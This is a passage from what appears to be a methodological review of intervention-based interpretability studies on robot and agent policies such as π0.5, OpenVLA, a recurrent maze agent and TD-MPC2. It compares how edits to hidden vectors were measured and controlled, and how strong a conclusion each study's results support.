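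To make the edits equal in size, they calculated at every time step how far h would move if the chosen autoencoder feature fell to 60% of its current value. They then moved h by exactly that distance along each of the other directions. For ICA they used the write direction. Each edit ran on 20 tasks, with ten starting positions per task:

| Edited direction | Success in π0.5 | Success in OpenVLA |
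|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 72.0% |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Principal component | 79.5% | 73.0% |
| One number in h | 83.0% | 71.0% |
| Independent component | 84.0% | 73.0% |
| Random direction | 89.0% | 70.5% |
| Difference in means | 90.5% | 72.5% |

Every edit made π0.5 worse. The random direction reduced success by 10 points, about half the 19.5-point drop for the principal component, so leaving out this control would have exaggerated the principal component's effect. But this was the best match out of 64 random directions, and an arbitrary one might have reduced success less. The difference in means had the smallest effect, even though it is the only direction computed directly from the key moments. Separating key moments from the rest of a run evidently doesn't make a direction important for success.

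The order of the directions is less certain than the reported confidence intervals suggest. For the principal component, the interval runs from 78.5 to 80.0%, whereas two hundred independent trials would give an interval of about 5.6 points on either side. We would expect an interval this narrow if Jin and colleagues resampled the trials within each task, as they did in another experiment, and the edit caused all ten trials to fail on four tasks and one trial to fail on a fifth. Such an interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. PCA and ICA differ by only nine trials, fewer than in a single task, so the difference is weak evidence that principal components matter more.

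In OpenVLA, none of the edits had a clear effect. They may have been too small. In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues set autoencoder features in the same layer to zero instead of reducing them to 60%. Zeroing features chosen by their activity around key moments lowered success from 68.0% to an average of 48.8%, while zeroing random features made almost no difference.

The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer and component edited. Jin and colleagues found that setting a single feature to zero in π0.5's vision-language network lowered average success by less than 3 points, whichever ranking they used to choose the feature. In the action expert, the same edit to a highly ranked feature usually reduced success to nearly zero. They interpret this as broad sensitivity in the action expert, not as evidence that each feature controls a particular event.

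#### Task success does not identify a concept

A drop in success rate doesn't show whether an edit changed the intended concept, changed something else, or made the arm unstable. To test whether the effects were specific to one task, Jin and colleagues chose autoencoder features from key moments in that task and weakened them in both that task and a different one. In π0.5, success fell by 24.0 points on the original task and 26.9 points on the other. In OpenVLA, it fell by 17.8 and 17.3 points. These figures reflect a correction to how the OpenVLA test paired tasks. Many of the features therefore seem to contribute to movements the tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

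How high the robot lifts an object is a more specific measure. Jin and colleagues amplified an autoencoder feature in π0.5 to 1.5 times its normal activity while the robot put a bowl on a stove. Over 30 new starting positions, the robot lifted the bowl 0.9 cm higher than without an edit and 2.2 cm higher than when they amplified a random feature. It still completed the task in 29 of 30 trials. Doubling the feature's activity raised the bowl by only 0.6 cm, so the effect did not keep growing with the size of the edit.

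The same approach was less successful elsewhere. Editing a second feature made the policy lift a carton of milk higher than it did without the edit, but no higher than editing a random feature did. When the instruction had nothing to do with the bowl, amplifying the first feature did not increase the lift. Jin and colleagues therefore claim only that these edits can adjust a movement the policy is already making. They didn't run the lift test on principal or independent components, so we can't tell from this study whether either method finds a direction for height.

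#### Edits over a whole run and over a short window

The effects of an edit applied at every step can build up. If the edit moves the robot's hand slightly off course, the next camera image will be unusual, and the policy may fail because it has rarely seen such an image in training. Researchers then blame the edited direction for failures that happen mainly because the robot is in an unfamiliar position.

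Jin and colleagues tested this with autoencoder features in π0.5's action expert. They used 12 tasks and 15 starting positions per task, all of which the unedited policy handled successfully. They set the chosen feature to zero for different lengths of time:

| When the edit applied | Success |
|---|---|
| Whole run | 16.7% |
| A 30-step window earlier in the run | 58.3% |
| Last 30 steps before completion | 71.1% |
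| Last 10 steps before completion | 83.9% |
| Random feature, last 30 steps | 91.7% |

They chose the windows in advance, based on the unedited run. The earlier window covers the steps before the last 30 in which the feature was most active. Editing in this window lowered success more on average, but the effect varied by task. On one task, success was 80% with edits in the earlier window and 40% with edits in the later one. On another, the rates were 0% and 46.7%.

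When the edit was applied throughout the run, every trial failed on ten of the tasks and succeeded on the other two, so the average success rate of 16.7% does not describe any individual task. The comparison of equal-sized edits also changed h at every step, but it was not repeated with short windows. Part of the damage from the PCA and ICA edits may therefore come from errors that built up over the run.

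#### An edit that improves a policy

An intervention that raises a policy's success rate is more informative than one that lowers it, because almost any disturbance can lower it. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the hidden vectors of π0.5 before and after reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and adds the shift to the original policy's hidden vectors. This raised success on tasks that depend on spatial relations from 85.0% to 92.0%, about 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning.

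The best step size differed between sets of tasks. On tasks with different goals, adding half the shift raised success from 82.8% to 88.2%, but adding twice the shift lowered it to 73.2%. On tasks with different objects, adding twice the shift worked best, raising success from 95.4% to 98.8%. Testing only the largest step could have suggested that the direction helps on one set of tasks and harms on another. Choosing the best of four step sizes after seeing the results also makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new tasks. The edits changed layers throughout the network at once, so they don't show which layer was responsible.

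### Transplanting a memory into a recurrent policy

A recurrent policy carries its hidden vector from one step to the next, so the vector acts as a memory. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* tests whether a small part of this memory is enough to guide behaviour. The agent moves through a 10 by 10 maze but sees only the 3 by 3 area around it. After each attempt, it returns to the start with its memory intact. It typically explores for about 250 steps before settling into an efficient route, and its hidden vector then follows a repeating loop.

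The study used canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions, one in each of two datasets, whose projections correlate as strongly as possible. One dataset contained the centres of the loops in the hidden space, and the other maps of the corresponding routes. The study first used PCA to reduce the dimensionality of both. Unlike PCA and ICA alone, this method uses information about behaviour to choose the directions.

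To intervene, the researchers took the memory of an agent that had already settled into a route, changed part of it, and gave it to the agent at the start of a new run. They measured how many steps the agent needed to settle:

| Starting memory | Most common settling time |
|---|---|
| Empty | About 250 steps |
| Complete memory from the settled agent | About 50 steps |
| Top canonical dimensions kept, others randomised | About 50 steps |
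| Top canonical dimensions randomised, others kept | About 250 steps |

The last row is the negative control. It shows that the other dimensions didn't contain enough information to replace the randomised ones. Together with the row above, this is good evidence that the agent used the top dimensions to skip its exploration.

How surprising the result is depends on K, the number of dimensions counted as "top", but the description of the procedure gives no value for K. If K is large, a random choice of dimensions might also preserve most of the memory, and the study reports no comparison with random subspaces.

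Settling time also measures whether the memory was useful, not which concept it contained. A more specific test would be to transplant a memory of a route that leads to a different goal and check whether the agent heads for that goal first.

As a control for the correlations, the researchers generated hidden vectors from a network with random weights and adjusted them to produce the same actions as the trained agent. These vectors' correlations with the route maps fell quickly after the third dimension, while the trained agent's stayed above 0.7 for at least ten. The match is therefore unlikely to come only from choosing the same actions. The transplant experiment covered only a maze agent with a standard recurrent network, but the correlations also appeared in other games and architectures.

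### Comparing an edit with what would really happen

The studies above judge an edit by whether the policy changed, or whether it changed in roughly the right direction. A simulated environment allows a stricter test. If an edit is supposed to change the state of the environment as the agent represents it, an analyst can use the simulator to determine exactly what should follow from that change.

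Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, used this approach on TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The task was to swing a pendulum upright. They trained 35 versions, five for each of seven settings. They ran PCA on a record of how each number in h responds to small changes in the input, and kept enough components to account for 99% of the variance. They then changed only the part of h inside this subspace, let the model predict the following steps, and compared its response with the simulator's:

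relative error = ‖model's response − simulator's response‖ / ‖simulator's response‖.

The formula also has a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A model that doesn't respond to the edit has a relative error of 1. For the standard settings, the average error was 1.00 after 5 steps, 1.61 after 10 and 2.09 after 25. Across all seven settings, the average ranged from 0.84 to 1.05 after 5 steps. After 10 and 25 steps, every average was above 1, so predicting no response would have been more accurate on average than using the edited model.

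This measure combines errors of direction and size. If the simulator's response is 1, model responses of 2.61 and −0.61 both have an error of 1.61, even though the first is in the right direction but too large and the second is in the wrong direction. Reporting the sign or angle of the response separately would distinguish these cases.

The result after 10 steps is the most informative because the models' ordinary predictions were reasonably good at that point. In six of the seven settings, they were significantly better than those of the strongest simple alternative, which looks up the most similar earlier observation. After 25 steps, the ordinary predictions were no better than assuming that the pendulum stays still, so a poor response to an edit isn't surprising.

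Even after 10 steps, the two tests aren't fully comparable. Francisco and colleagues tested the edits on states outside the training data, where the pendulum moved unusually fast, but tested ordinary predictions on recorded experience. The model may predict badly in those unusual states with or without an edit. They also had to translate the hidden vectors back into observations with a linear map, which could add errors. They acknowledge that the relevant information might be nonlinear or lie outside the chosen subspace. Comparisons with random subspaces and untrained models would have helped separate these possibilities, but Francisco and colleagues report neither for this test.

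Francisco and colleagues contrast their work with Zhang's earlier experiments on world models for the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Zhang used probes and interventions and found that the models' representations affect their predictions. Both findings can be true, because an edit can change what a model predicts without making the prediction match what would really happen.

### How the studies compare

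The studies' success rates can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. A large, reliable drop in task success, for example, may not be evidence about any named concept. The table therefore compares what each study measured, what it compared the edits with, and how strong a conclusion the result supports.

| Study | Readout | Comparison | Strength of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
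| Afifi | Not stated | None reported for the edits | Weak: direction-level scores are close to guessing under the simplest definition |
| *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* | Preference for turning left or right | Original and swapped instructions | Strong that the direction carries the instruction, but only in very small models |
| Jin and colleagues, equal-sized edits | Task success | Selected random direction with the same step size | Moderate that π0.5 is sensitive to the PCA and ICA directions, with no evidence about named concepts |
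| *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* | Task success | Unedited policy and several step sizes | Moderate that the shift improves the policy, with no single layer identified |
| *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* | Steps needed to settle into a route | Randomising the top dimensions instead of the others | Moderate to strong that the subspace carries useful memory, depending on its size |
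| Francisco and colleagues | Predicted movement of a pendulum | Simulator's response to the same change | Moderate that edits in this subspace don't reproduce the real dynamics |
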